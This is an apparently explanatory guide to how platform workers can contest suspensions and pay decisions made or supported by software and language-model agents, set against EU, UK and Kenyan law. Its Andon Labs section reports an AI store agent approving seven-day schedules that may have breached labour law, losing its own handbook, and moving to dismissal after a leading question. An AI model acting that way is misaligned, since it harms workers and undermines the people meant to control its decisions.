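# How Platform Workers Can Contest Decisions Made by Language-Model Managers

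## How platforms manage workers by software and what language models add

A digital labour platform is a company that connects customers with people who do short, separately paid jobs, usually through an app. Uber sells car rides and deliveries this way, and other platforms sell cleaning, translation or data labelling. The people who do these jobs are called platform workers. Some are employees, and many are legally self-employed. Few of them ever deal with a human manager. Software assigns the jobs, monitors the work, sets the pay and applies penalties, which is called algorithmic management.

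Most of that software is older and simpler than a large language model, the kind of AI system behind Claude and ChatGPT that reads and writes text. Most of the disputes that have reached court also concern the older software. Language models can handle material that the older programs could not, such as a customer's complaint, a chat log or a letter of appeal, and this changes what a worker has to argue against.

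### From a job offer to a blocked account

When a customer orders a ride or a meal, the app typically finds available workers nearby, estimates how soon each could arrive and offers the job to one of them. That worker has a few seconds to accept. Pay depends on distance and expected time, and often on how many other customers are ordering then. Afterwards the customer can give one to five stars or file a complaint. The app logs all of this, along with refused offers, cancelled jobs and the route of the worker's phone.

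Uber's *Putting Fairness in the Driver's Seat* (2026), a public post on how the company removes people from its app, includes a sample driver profile. The profile shows a 4.90 rating, a 90% acceptance rate, a 4% cancellation rate and an 87% "driving insight score", next to a notice that two reports await a response.

A suspension blocks a worker's account temporarily, and a deactivation closes it permanently. Uber says that deactivations are rare and that most access problems are temporary, such as an expired document or lapsed insurance, which drivers can often fix themselves. The company may also block only some types of work. For example, a courier with a problem over an alcohol delivery might lose alcohol orders but keep food orders.

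Even a temporary block can be serious. Workers are paid by the job and can only get jobs on a platform through their account, so their earnings there stop as soon as they are blocked, often with no notice period. They still have to make any payments on a car or scooter, and they usually can't transfer a rating built up over thousands of trips to a rival app. A conventional employer that suspends someone over a disputed complaint may keep paying wages while it investigates, but a self-employed courier usually earns nothing in the meantime, even if the complaint turns out to be false.

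Contestation means a worker argues that a decision was wrong and that the platform should reverse or correct it. Recourse means the worker doesn't dispute the decision but changes their conduct or data to get a better one next time, for instance by renewing an insurance certificate.

### One suspended courier, three kinds of software

An invented case helps show how the software differs. A bicycle courier who delivers meals receives three "not delivered" complaints from customers within twelve days. On the third order, the courier's phone was 350 metres from the customer's address when the courier marked the meal as delivered. That evening the platform suspends the account because it suspects the courier of fraudulently keeping the food. The courier says all three meals arrived. In a chat message about the third order, the customer asked for the meal at the back gate, which opens onto another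 street. The courier has no evidence beyond memory for the first two deliveries.

The simplest tool a platform might use is a threshold rule, which triggers a consequence when a number crosses a set value. Suppose a platform suspends anyone whose last 100 ratings average below 4.6. A worker with ninety fives and ten ones averages exactly 4.60 and keeps the account. If one of those fives were a one, the average would be 4.56 and the worker would be suspended because of a single customer's rating. The rule's trace consists of the ratings, the cut-off and the date, so a worker who receives it can recalculate the average, then dispute a particular rating or the cut-off itself. One screen in Uber's post shows a driver who has lost access to ride opportunities because of low ratings, though the post does not give the cut-off. For the courier, the equivalent might be a rule that three "not delivered"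 complaints in fourteen days open a fraud check.

A trained fraud score comes from examples instead of a fixed rule. Engineers collect past cases that staff have labelled as fraud or not fraud, and fit a statistical model to the measurements that separated the two groups. There may be hundreds of these, such as the number of complaints, the distance between phone and address, and the age of the account. The model gives each new case a score, say between 0 and 1, and the platform chooses the score at which it acts. Say the courier scores 0.87 against a cut-off of 0.80. The score can be read as an 87% chance of guilt only if the platform has checked its scores against how cases turned out. The trace consists of the measurements, the model version and the score, and an engineer can normally use it to reproduce the 0.87. But it contains no written reason. The model received the 350 metres only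 as a distance, and received nothing about the back gate message unless someone had built a measurement for it.

A language-model agent is a large language model that can read files, use tools and take actions, such as changing the status of an account. It reads the complaints in the customers' own words, the chat, the courier's history, the platform's fraud policy and any instructions the operator has written. It then writes a finding, a recommendation or a notice to the courier, and with the right tool it can also block the account. It is the only one of the three kinds of software that could read the back-gate message and connect it with the 350 metres. It could also miss the connection, or never receive the message, since it works only from what its operator or tools give it. Two runs on the same file may also give different answers.

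An agent can leave a much longer trace: the instructions, each document it retrieved, each action it took, the model version and the output. If the platform keeps these with the evidence and the rule it applied, it has a decision record that someone can later use to reconstruct the decision. The notice alone may read fluently, but researchers have reason to doubt that such text always describes what caused the model's output.

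Platforms can also use the three in sequence. In the courier's case, suppose the third complaint triggers the rule, the score is 0.87, and an agent then reads the file and recommends suspension.

### Where a language model can enter

Content moderation is a useful comparison because it also runs from a complaint through a finding and a penalty to an appeal. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) surveys how language models fit into that process. It covers harassment, scams and other online abuse, so its findings apply to managing workers only by analogy. A platform that manages workers could use a model in four places.

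A language model can read the complaints, chats and documents and reduce them to a label or a summary. Kath and colleagues describe models that condense long evidence for human reviewers. They also report that, in one line of research, models that had to explain why a post was toxic often cleaned up the language and so left out the words that made it toxic. A summary of the courier's file might read "three non-delivery complaints, location mismatch on the third". This would be accurate, but a reviewer who saw only the summary would not know about the back gate.

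A model can also recommend a decision, which a person must approve before it takes effect, or make the decision itself. Running a large model on every event is often too slow and expensive, according to Kath and colleagues, so platforms tend to use smaller models for most events and reserve the large one for unclear cases. The choice of model may bias the outcome. The survey cites tests in which some models, such as Flan-T5, flagged too little abuse, while LLaMA-2-Chat and GPT-3.5 flagged too much. Those models are now old, so the tests are weak evidence of how current ones behave, but they do suggest that a platform should measure whether the model it uses flags too much or too little.

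The third use is writing the statement of reasons, which tells a worker what the platform decided, on which facts and under which rule. The EU's directive on platform work requires such a statement when software takes or supports a decision to suspend an account. The model that writes the statement may be separate from the software that made the decision. If the model receives only "score 0.87, suspend", it can still produce a confident-sounding explanation, but that explanation will be a guess about how the other software calculated the score.

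Finally, a model can answer the appeal by reading the courier's reply, comparing it with the file, and drafting or issuing a response. Kath and colleagues present the model at this stage as support for human reviewers, who make the judgement. If the platform uses the same model and the same incomplete file for both the suspension and the appeal, it will probably decide the appeal without the missing chat message too.

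### The Andon Labs dismissal

The best-known case of a language model helping to end someone's job comes from a shop rather than a platform. In April 2026, the AI research company Andon Labs opened Andon Market in San Francisco and put Luna, an agent built on Anthropic's model Claude, in charge of it. According to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), Luna was given a company credit card, internet access and a budget of $100,000, and was told to design the shop, choose the stock and hire staff. Andon Labs is the legal employer and guarantees the staff their pay. At the launch, the company promised that "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", but added "For now" (Fortune, 2026).

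Luna handled much of the daily management without human approval. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in the agent's name, lists changes to employees' schedules among the decisions Luna made one week that no human had approved first. Luna approved seven-day working weeks that may have breached California labour law, according to TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarised reporting by The Decoder.

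Shortly before the hiring, Luna had written an employee handbook under which three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would bring a formal written warning and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. One employee then came late to 17 of 23 shifts, once opening the shop 68 minutes late. TechFeed reports that Luna formally recorded only six of these late arrivals. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026), which draws on Andon Labs' own post of 14 August, reports that the employee asked to buy snacks on the company card. Luna agreed, then withdrew permission, and the employee bought them anyway. Another time, Luna wrote "STOP" when the employee was about to leave the shop unattended.

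Throughout this, Luna did not apply the handbook, which had dropped out of the text the model was working from. People at Andon Labs eventually told Luna to run "a deep memory search" for its own guidelines. Luna found them and at first proposed only a warning. It recommended dismissal only after a company representative told it about earlier conversations with the employee and asked a leading question, whether this was the right person for the job. Perrigo (2026) covered the case for TIME in *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*, and the Ukrainian outlet Texty reports what the management logs contained in *У США ШІ-менеджер уперше звільнив реального працівника*.

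The recommendation cited lateness, breaches of the spending rules, ignored instructions and unreliability. TechFeed reports that it also offered the alternative of a final written warning with a two-week improvement plan. People at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. Pirate Wires (2026) reports that Luna had advised delivering the news in a conversation, which meant a human had to do it.

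Saying that "an AI fired a worker" overstates what happened, because people reminded it to act, supplied part of the history, asked the decisive question and gave the final approval. The Star quotes Andon Labs conceding that this was "one where we had to remind her to act". The company also has an interest in the publicity, and Barmann treats the shop as partly a stunt.

The published accounts disagree on whether the employee had already received a formal warning, which was the first step under the handbook. That question would be central to any appeal. The Next Web reports months of progressive warnings and extra training. TechFeed reports that a researcher told Luna there had been several formal discussions, including written warnings, while Texty mentions only spoken conversations. Yet TechFeed also cites an earlier Andon Labs finding that Luna and a sister agent in Stockholm had given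 no warnings for 27 unexcused late arrivals. Staff at the lab may have given the warnings themselves. A decision record would settle the matter. Without one, the employee would have to contest a disciplinary history that differs from one account to another.

News reports disagree about which model Luna ran on. The Star names Claude Opus 4.8, while The Next Web names Claude Sonnet 4.6. A photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* shows that by December the tablet on the shop counter read "Claude Fable 5.2". Anyone who asked Luna to reconsider that month would therefore probably have been dealing with a different model from the one that made the recommendation.

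Andon Labs replayed the scenario with seven models, three times each. Four recommended dismissal every time, TechFeed reports, while GPT-5.6 Terra never did. In a later test, the older GPT-4o chose dismissal in 20% of runs. Three runs per model is a small sample, but it is enough to show that the same facts can lead to a person's dismissal under one model and not under another.

Prompting also changed the models' decisions. When Andon Labs gave them a doubtful candidate for the vacant post, they favoured hiring in all 21 runs. After the lab reminded them of the problems with the previous employee, they favoured checking references first in 18 of the 21.

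Luna's mistakes mostly favoured the employee, since a more consistent manager would have acted on the lateness much sooner. The case is therefore weak evidence that language models dismiss people too readily. It is better evidence that an agent can lose a document that should govern its decision and carry on without it. The document lost in the shop was a rule that counted against the employee, but in the courier's case it could just as well be the message about the back gate.

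### Uber's account of its own process

Uber describes a more formal procedure in a post. When a report could threaten an account, the company aims "whenever possible" to alert the driver or courier, who can read the details and respond in the app, with recordings or other files. Uber then reviews the report alongside the response and tries to filter out false claims. It disregards low ratings caused by things outside the driver's control, and uses software to help find complaints that customers made solely to get a refund. After a deactivation, the worker receives a message with the reason, an outline of the review process and a button to request a review in the app's Review Center. Uber says that "Every appeal is evaluated by a real person—never by automated systems alone."

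An earlier, undated post by Uber shows some limits of the process. Many US states require the company to cut off a driver after a complaint of suspected impairment, so the driver loses access before anyone has determined whether the complaint is true. Uber pays for a drug test if the driver wants to disprove it. In the same post, Uber says workers should be able to request a review if they lose access for more than seven days and cannot resolve the problem themselves, except in the most serious cases. A courier suspended for five days would therefore have no assured review. The 2026 post mentions no minimum length of suspension.

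Uber's promise of "a real person" covers appeals, but the post does not make clear who or what makes the first decision. "Never by automated systems alone" also leaves room for software to summarise the file or suggest an answer to the person who signs off. The promise's value to the courier would depend on how much that person can see and how free they are to disagree.

There is little public evidence that large platforms use language models for any of this. Uber's post does not mention them, the survey by Kath and colleagues concerns online abuse, and Andon Market has only a handful of staff. A suspended courier therefore cannot tell from this evidence whether a language model read the complaints, and has good reason to ask the platform.

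## What EU law requires when a platform suspends, rates or pays a worker

A courier in the European Union who loses a platform account can draw on two main laws. *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, is the newer and more specific of the two. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs what organisations may do with personal data.

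A regulation applies directly in all 27 EU member states, while a directive requires each state to pass its own law, a step called transposition. The deadline for transposing the Platform Work Directive was 2 December 2026, and most states missed it. In much of the EU, workers therefore cannot yet enforce the directive's rights, described first below, against a platform.

Neither law singles out language models. Both cover them along with simpler software, but the leading judgment on explanations concerns an ordinary credit score.

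### Which workers and which software the directive covers

The directive's chapter on algorithmic management protects everyone who does platform work, including the self-employed, although the directive reserves the phrase "platform worker" for employees. It covers work done in the EU, wherever the platform has its headquarters. Wray (2026) notes in *The Platform Work Directive*, a guide for the European Trade Union Confederation, that this includes online tasks such as data labelling. Wray also reports the European Commission's view that the directive excludes people who work without a registered account, many of whom are undocumented migrants.

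Some couriers have a contract with a subcontractor instead of the platform. They must get the same protection as couriers who contract with the platform directly. Wray notes that this is difficult in practice, because the platform would have to review decisions made by the software it runs but has no contract with the courier who wants the review.

Article 2 defines an automated decision-making system as one that platforms use to "take or support" decisions that significantly affect workers. Its examples include recruitment, access to jobs, earnings, working time and the suspension of accounts. Because of the word "support", the threshold rule, the fraud score and the agent's recommendation in the invented courier case all qualify. A model that only summarises the complaints would probably also qualify if the person who decides relies on the summary. A platform therefore still has a duty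 to explain the decision when an employee gives the final approval.

The directive doesn't define "significantly". Wray suggests using the directive's list of examples as a guide, which includes the price of a single job. A platform could still object that a difference of a few cents on one delivery isn't significant, and it might win.

### Data that the software may not use

Article 7 forbids platforms from using such software to process data on a worker's emotional or psychological state or private conversations, including those with colleagues or union representatives. Platforms may not collect data while someone is neither working nor offering to work, so they can't track a courier's phone after the courier logs off. They also may not predict whether a worker will exercise rights such as joining a union, infer traits such as ethnicity or health, or identify a worker by matching biometric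 data against a database. The bans apply from the start of recruitment, even to software that has only minor effects on workers.

Article 7's prohibitions are harder to comply with when using a language model than when using a fraud score. Engineers can leave forbidden data out of a score, but a language model reads all the text it receives. If a courier writes "I've been so anxious since the accident" to the support desk, and an agent reads that chat when it considers a suspension, the agent is processing data on the courier's psychological state. Article 7 has no exception for consent or for information that workers volunteer.

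The same problem arises if the model writes "courier became hostile" in its summary without being asked about mood. A platform could remove passages that reveal a worker's mood before messages reach the model, but software that detects anxiety in a message in order to delete it has arguably already processed the data. Having a person remove the passages would avoid this but cost more.

The directive doesn't define a private conversation either. A group chat between couriers clearly falls under the ban. The customer's message about the back gate is harder to place, because it was exchanged between two individuals but concerned the delivery and was sent on the platform's own channel. It should probably be treated as a work message, since Article 7 would otherwise stop an agent from reading the one document that helps the courier. Even if the message is private, a human reviewer could read it,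 because the ban applies only to automated systems.

### What the platform must disclose in advance

Under Article 9, platforms must tell workers in writing which automated systems they use, what kinds of decisions these systems make or support, and the grounds for suspending accounts or refusing payment. They must also disclose the systems' main parameters and their relative importance. Workers should receive a concise version of this information by their first working day, before any change that affects their working conditions, and whenever they ask. They can also request a detailed version.

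A useful notice would tell the courier that three "not delivered" complaints in fourteen days trigger a fraud check. A language model, however, has no fixed weight for the number of complaints, so its "relative importance" has no straightforward meaning. The platform could instead disclose the policy and instructions it gives the model and the kinds of document the model reads. Article 9 doesn't expressly require the platform to say that the system is a language model.

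Workers also have a right to take their data, including ratings and reviews, with them and can have the platform send it directly to a third party. But a rival platform doesn't have to give those ratings any weight.

### Who decides, and what the worker receives

Under Article 10(5) of the directive, any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account "shall be taken by a human being". The same applies to other decisions that do equivalent harm. There is no exception for short suspensions or partial blocks, so a courier blocked only from alcohol orders would also be protected. A platform would breach the article if it let a threshold rule, or an agent using a tool, block accounts without a human decision, but either may flag a case for a person to decide. The article sets no standard for how closely that person must study the file.

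Platforms must also employ enough trained people to oversee the software, give them authority to override it, and protect them from dismissal or other punishment for doing so. At least every two years, platforms must evaluate how the software's decisions affect workers and involve workers' representatives in the evaluation.

Under Article 11, a worker can get an oral or written explanation of any decision that an automated decision-making system took or supported, and can talk to a contact person who has the training and authority to clarify what happened. For more serious decisions, the platform must also provide a written statement of reasons, without waiting for a request, no later than the day the decision takes effect.

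The table applies the directive's wording to typical decisions that software took or supported.

| Decision | Explanation and contact person | Written reasons | Review on request | Human must decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending, restricting or closing an account | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Refusing to pay for completed work | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if as harmful as a suspension |
| Changing the worker's contractual status | Yes | Yes | Yes | If it ends the contract or is as harmful |
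| Changing an essential term, such as the basic pay rate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if as harmful as a suspension |
| Allocating or pricing one job, or lowering a rating, with a significant effect | Yes | Only if it has similar effects or touches an essential term | Yes, read literally | Only if as harmful as a suspension |
| Any decision with only a minor effect | No | No | No | No |

Ratings are the hardest to classify. A fall from 4.71 to 4.70 may change nothing, but if falling below 4.60 cuts off a courier's work, the effect resembles a suspension, and the courier can argue that the platform owes written reasons. The right to review is broad because Article 11(2) applies to "the decisions referred to in paragraph 1", and that paragraph covers both levels of explanation.

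Article 11, titled "Human review", only obliges the platform to reply. It doesn't require the reviewer to be someone other than the person who suspended the account, and it doesn't expressly forbid the platform from using a language model to draft the reply.

### Counting the days

Suppose the platform suspends the courier on day 0, effective immediately. It must give the courier written reasons that day. If it receives the courier's request for a review on day 10, it has two weeks, until day 24, to send a "sufficiently precise and adequately substantiated" written reply.

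If the suspension infringed the courier's rights, however, Article 11(3) requires the platform to rectify it within two weeks of "the adoption of the decision". Read literally, this sets the deadline at day 14, ten days before the platform has to answer the complaint.

The two weeks for rectification appear to run from the original decision, because Article 11(3) refers to the decision in paragraph 1. A platform might argue that "the decision" means the outcome of the review, which would move the deadline to as late as day 38. It makes more sense to read the article as creating two separate duties, one to find and correct mistakes within two weeks, whether or not anyone complains, and another to answer complaints. On this reading, a platform that discovers the mistake on day 24 is already late. National laws could settle the point. Meanwhile, a worker who asks for a review on the day of the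 suspension avoids the problem, because both deadlines then fall on day 14.

The directive sets no deadline for requesting a review and no minimum length of suspension before a worker can request one. Uber's policy of guaranteeing a review only after seven days without access would therefore not comply with the directive if the company applied it in the EU. But Article 11 doesn't require the platform to reopen the account while it considers the request, so a courier could lose weeks of income even if the platform replies on time.

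When a platform can't rectify an unlawful decision, it must offer adequate compensation. In every case it must also take steps to prevent similar decisions, which may mean changing the software or no longer using it.

### The exclusion of "business users"

Article 11(5) excludes workers who are also "business users" under Regulation 2019/1150, an earlier EU law on online marketplaces and similar services. Broadly, a business user is a company, or an individual acting commercially or professionally, that offers goods or services to consumers through an online intermediary. The directive presumably excludes them because that regulation has its own rules on giving reasons and handling complaints.

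A self-employed cleaner who sets an hourly price and finds households through an app fits the definition fairly well. A data labeller whose only customers are companies doesn't, because companies aren't consumers. The courier is a harder case. The platform could say that a self-employed courier offers deliveries to consumers. The courier could reply that the platform sells the delivery and sets its price, while the courier only supplies the labour.

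The exclusion should not apply to employees, since they don't act as businesses. This is one reason the directive's rule on employment status matters for appeals. Under this rule, a worker must be presumed to be an employee if the facts indicate that the platform directs and controls the work, unless the platform proves otherwise.

Business users lose only the rights in Article 11. They keep the data bans, the right to advance information and the rule that a human must make the decision to suspend them. But because the directive gives them no right to reasons, they may struggle to find out whether a human made that decision.

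### Taking the dispute outside the platform

Article 18 requires member states to give workers access to impartial dispute resolution and compensation, even after their contract has ended. Under Article 19, unions and other bodies with a legitimate interest can bring proceedings for one or more workers. Representatives of self-employed workers have narrower powers in some respects. Under Article 15, for example, they can request a review only to protect the worker's personal data. Platforms must also provide workers with a private way to contact each other and their representatives, and may not monitor it.

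Workers often have the most difficulty with evidence, because the platform holds the file. Article 21 requires that courts be able to order a platform to disclose relevant evidence, including confidential information, with measures to protect that information. In a case involving a language-model agent, the evidence could include the whole decision record. But a court can only order disclosure of records that still exist, and Article 21 does not require the platform to keep them.

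Articles 22 and 23 protect workers from retaliation. If the courier requests a review on Monday and the platform permanently closes the account on Thursday, the courier can demand the reasons in writing. If a court finds that the timing or other facts suggest retaliation, the platform generally has to prove that it had another reason.

Under Article 24, data protection authorities enforce the data protection aspects of Articles 7 to 11. They can impose fines up to the GDPR's higher limit, which is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. A worker who wants compensation has to claim it separately.

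### What the GDPR adds

Three articles of the GDPR matter most here. Article 13 requires an organisation that collects data from someone to tell them about any automated decision-making and give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. Article 15(1)(h) lets the person ask for the same information later, and the rest of Article 15 gives them access to the data itself. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

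Article 22 makes exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

The GDPR is narrower than the directive because it covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In cases about Uber and the ride-hailing company Ola, the Amsterdam appeal court held that the right to know the logic behind a decision applies only to fully automated decisions (Metikoš, 2025, *Dun & Bradstreet en het recht op een uitleg*, a Dutch case note). The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, later held in SCHUFA that producing a score can itself count as such a decision if the final decision depends heavily on it.

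If a person genuinely decides on a suspension, as the directive requires, the decision is no longer solely automated, and the worker may lose the GDPR right to information about the logic behind it. That right remains useful when the person did little more than confirm a score, or when software alone sets prices, job offers or ratings, provided the effect on the worker is serious enough.

### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

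The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) is the main authority on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, CK, based on an automated credit assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic behind the assessment.

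The agency challenged the order, arguing that a trade secret protected it from disclosing more. An Austrian court ruled against it in 2019. The agency had given CK a score and stated that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". This information may also have been wrong, because the score showed very good credit while the actual assessment had led to the refusal.

CK then asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling. The city refused because it considered that the agency had already provided enough information, although the agency had added nothing since the ruling. CK challenged the refusal in an administrative court, which appointed an expert. The expert considered that CK needed the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value given to each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also considered that the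 agency should list scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after, so that CK could check this information. The Austrian court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR required the agency to disclose all of this.

In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. To help them contest the decision, the explanation must let them understand which of their data the software used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". An organisation can't refuse to explain on the grounds that its system is complicated. But the Court held that providing an algorithm or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because neither is sufficiently concise and intelligible.

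A platform might give an acceptable explanation by telling the person how far different data would have changed the result. For example, it might tell the courier that the fraud score would have been 0.74 with two complaints instead of three, below the cut-off of 0.80. The courier would then know that disproving any one complaint could be enough. On its own, though, this helps more with recourse than with contestation, because the courier learns what would have produced a better score but not why the platform believed the third complaint.

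With a language-model agent, the platform would have to run the agent repeatedly on the file, with and without the back-gate message, because two runs on the same file can give different answers. The judgment doesn't address this, as it concerned a score calculated by a fixed method.

### Trade secrets and the criticism of the judgment

The Court also held that the GDPR rules out a provision like Austria's, which generally denied access when it would reveal a business or trade secret. A company that believes an explanation would expose trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides case by case how much the person may see.

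In *CJEU confirms "right of explanation"*, the law firm Stibbe identifies practical problems with giving alleged trade secrets to data protection authorities. Most authorities have no legal power to decide whether something is a trade secret. It is also unclear how much a company must hand over, and the authorities' computers may be easier to break into than the company's own. Stibbe advises companies to find ways to explain their systems without revealing trade secrets. Such explanations would suit most workers too, since they rarely need to see the source code.

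Metikoš (2025), a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, is more critical, and in *Dun & Bradstreet* calls the judgment a "pyrrhic victory" for people who want to contest AI decisions. One objection is that authorities already have too much work, so a company can use the balancing procedure to delay an explanation until only the most patient claimants are left. The Dutch case note reports that Uber and Ola had unsuccessfully invoked trade secrets and other people's privacy in court, and the new procedure might make such arguments worth raising again.

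In a case described in the same note, a Dutch court did accept the argument that an explanation by the bank Bunq could help people evade its fraud detection and so undermine its duties under financial law. A delivery platform accusing a courier of fraud might make a similar argument, but it would have a weaker case without a bank's legal duties.

The other objection is that explanations may be inaccurate. Metikoš (2025) writes in *A Procedural Sedative* that the Court has recognised a right to an explanation but "not a right to an accurate explanation". The company chooses what to disclose, has an interest in avoiding blame, and may not be able to explain a complex model reliably. Different methods can produce contradictory explanations of the same model, and outside experts can't check an explanation without technical details. When the stakes are high, Metikoš would prefer companies to use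 simpler models whose workings people can follow.

This slightly overstates the law. The Court required an explanation of the principles "actually applied", and held that Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain any difference between the real result and the one it had shown CK. A false explanation therefore breaches the GDPR. But CK didn't get the expert's list, which would have let her find out for herself that an explanation was false. Her case came to light partly because the score so openly contradicted the refusal, a clue that a courier would not have if the explanation were fluent and consistent but wrong.

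The Court also did not say exactly how much detail is enough. *Going beyond computer says no* (2026), an article in the Tilburg Law Review, argues that the meaning of "meaningful" is still unsettled and proposes guidelines drawn from computer science and US standards agencies.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024, classes much software for managing workers as high-risk, including systems that influence dismissals, monitor performance or allocate tasks according to a worker's behaviour. Article 86 gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the part such a system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision doesn't have to be solely automated, so the right could help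 a courier even if a human approved the suspension. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

Employers that use high-risk systems will also have to inform workers beforehand, assign competent people to oversee the systems, and keep automatically generated logs for at least six months. Those logs could form part of a decision record. The duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus delayed them to 2 December 2027 for this kind of software and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026).

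It is unclear whether workers can use Article 86 before then. The article sits outside the chapter containing the postponed duties but depends on that chapter's classification of systems as high-risk. Metikoš also worries that courts will read Article 86 as narrowly as the GDPR's right to an explanation.

Since February 2025, employers may not use AI to infer emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines limit this ban to emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a face or voice, so it doesn't cover a model that judges mood from typed messages. Article 7 of the EU's Platform Work Directive does cover such a model.

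### What workers can use in December 2026

All but four member states missed the directive's deadline, according to Stawiska's (2026) EUobserver report, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*. Haász (2026), on the Hungarian site 444, names the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws on the employment status of platform workers. This is a press count, and others may differ. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) counted three states, without Lithuania, in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*.

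Simet and Bacciarelli report that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. Bronowicka and Kocher write in *Employees without Employers* (2026) that the Bundesrat, which represents Germany's federal states, had called on the German government to present one before the deadline.

The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reports that on deadline day the Commission urged states to transpose the directive "swiftly, fully and effectively". If the Commission acts against a state, it starts with a formal letter. In September it gave governments two months to answer such letters about other late directives, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026). The Court of Justice can eventually impose fines, such as the €34 million that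 Simet and Bacciarelli mention for Germany's late whistle-blower law. These steps don't help a courier whose account is closed today. Stawiska reports union warnings that some countries plan to weaken existing labour laws, although states can't use the directive to justify reducing the general level of protection that platform workers already have.

In a state without a transposing law, a worker generally can't enforce the directive against a private platform. The Court of Justice confirmed in Faccini Dori (1994) that an untransposed directive can't by itself impose duties on private parties. The directive can still help indirectly, because Marleasing (1990) requires national courts to interpret existing national law in line with a directive as far as they can. Under Francovich (1991), a worker can sometimes claim damages from the state for losses caused by its failure to transpose, but the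 process is slow for someone trying to recover a few weeks' earnings.

Meanwhile, the GDPR applies in every member state, and breaking existing law can lead to large fines. Simet and Bacciarelli report that Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 over automated dismissals, months before the directive's deadline. A suspended courier in Berlin can ask for the personal data in the file, including the phone location, the fraud score and the parts of any complaints that concern the courier. The platform normally has a month to answer, and up to two more if the request is complex.

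The courier can also ask whether software alone made the decision and, if so, what logic it used. But if an employee approved an agent's recommendation, the platform may answer that the decision wasn't solely automated and that it therefore doesn't have to explain the logic. The directive would still entitle the courier to an explanation, because the agent supported the decision. In Germany, however, that right depends on a law for which the government had not yet published a draft.

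## What workers in the UK, Kenya and the United States can rely on

Outside the EU, a worker who loses a platform account usually has to build a case from laws written for other purposes. In the UK these are employment, discrimination and data protection law, and Kenyan drivers have also used their country's constitution. US federal law offers contractors very little protection, so some cities and states have passed their own laws on account deactivation. Platforms are challenging several of these laws in court.

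The leading cases in all three countries concern older software, such as star-rating and face-matching systems, or no identifiable software. None tested a suspension that a language model had recommended.

### Worker status in the UK

UK employment law has a category called "workers" between employees and the self-employed. Workers personally do work for a business that isn't their own client or customer. In Uber v Aslam (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Uber drivers were workers, although their contracts described them as independent.

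The Court looked at how the app controlled drivers in practice, and Uber's algorithmic management was much of the evidence that won the drivers their status. Uber set the fares and the contract terms, limited contact between drivers and passengers, and logged drivers off for a time if they refused too many trips. Drivers whose average rating stayed below 4.4 after several warnings lost their accounts.

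Worker status brings the minimum wage, paid holiday and protection against unlawful deductions from pay, but only employees can claim unfair dismissal. An Uber driver with worker status therefore can't ask an employment tribunal to rule that a deactivation was unreasonable, or that nobody properly investigated the complaint behind it. From January 2027, the Employment Rights Act 2025 will normally let employees claim unfair dismissal after six months' work instead of two years, but it doesn't extend the claim to workers.

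Workers can still bring narrower claims. A tribunal can compensate a worker whom a platform removed for a discriminatory reason or for whistleblowing, such as reporting a safety problem. Workers may also bring a companion to a disciplinary hearing, but this is of little use if the platform never holds one.

A courier may not have worker status. In 2023 the UK Supreme Court held that Deliveroo riders were not in an employment relationship for the purposes of trade union rights, mainly because they were free to send someone else to make a delivery. The suspended courier from the invented case would have to check whether the contract allows substitutes and whether couriers actually use them.

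### The Manjang settlement over facial checks

Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier, began delivering for Uber Eats in Oxford in 2019. He regularly had to submit a selfie through the app, and software compared it with his profile photograph. In 2021 Uber Eats closed his account because the software had found repeated mismatches. Manjang said the selfies were of him. He brought a race discrimination claim in an employment tribunal, with funding from the Equality and Human Rights Commission and the App Drivers and Couriers Union.

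Part of the claim was for indirect discrimination. This occurs when a company applies the same practice to everyone, the practice puts one group at a particular disadvantage, and the company can't justify it as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The claimant doesn't have to prove that anyone intended to discriminate, or explain how the software works. But he needs evidence that the software fails more often for Black people, which is hard for a single courier to get because he knows only about his own failed checks and the platform has the figures for everyone else.

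The tribunal refused Uber's request to dismiss the claim early. Uber and Manjang settled for an undisclosed sum in March 2024, before the final hearing, and Manjang went back to delivering for Uber Eats. Uber maintained that its checks included robust human review, but no tribunal has decided how much the human reviewers did or whether the software discriminated.

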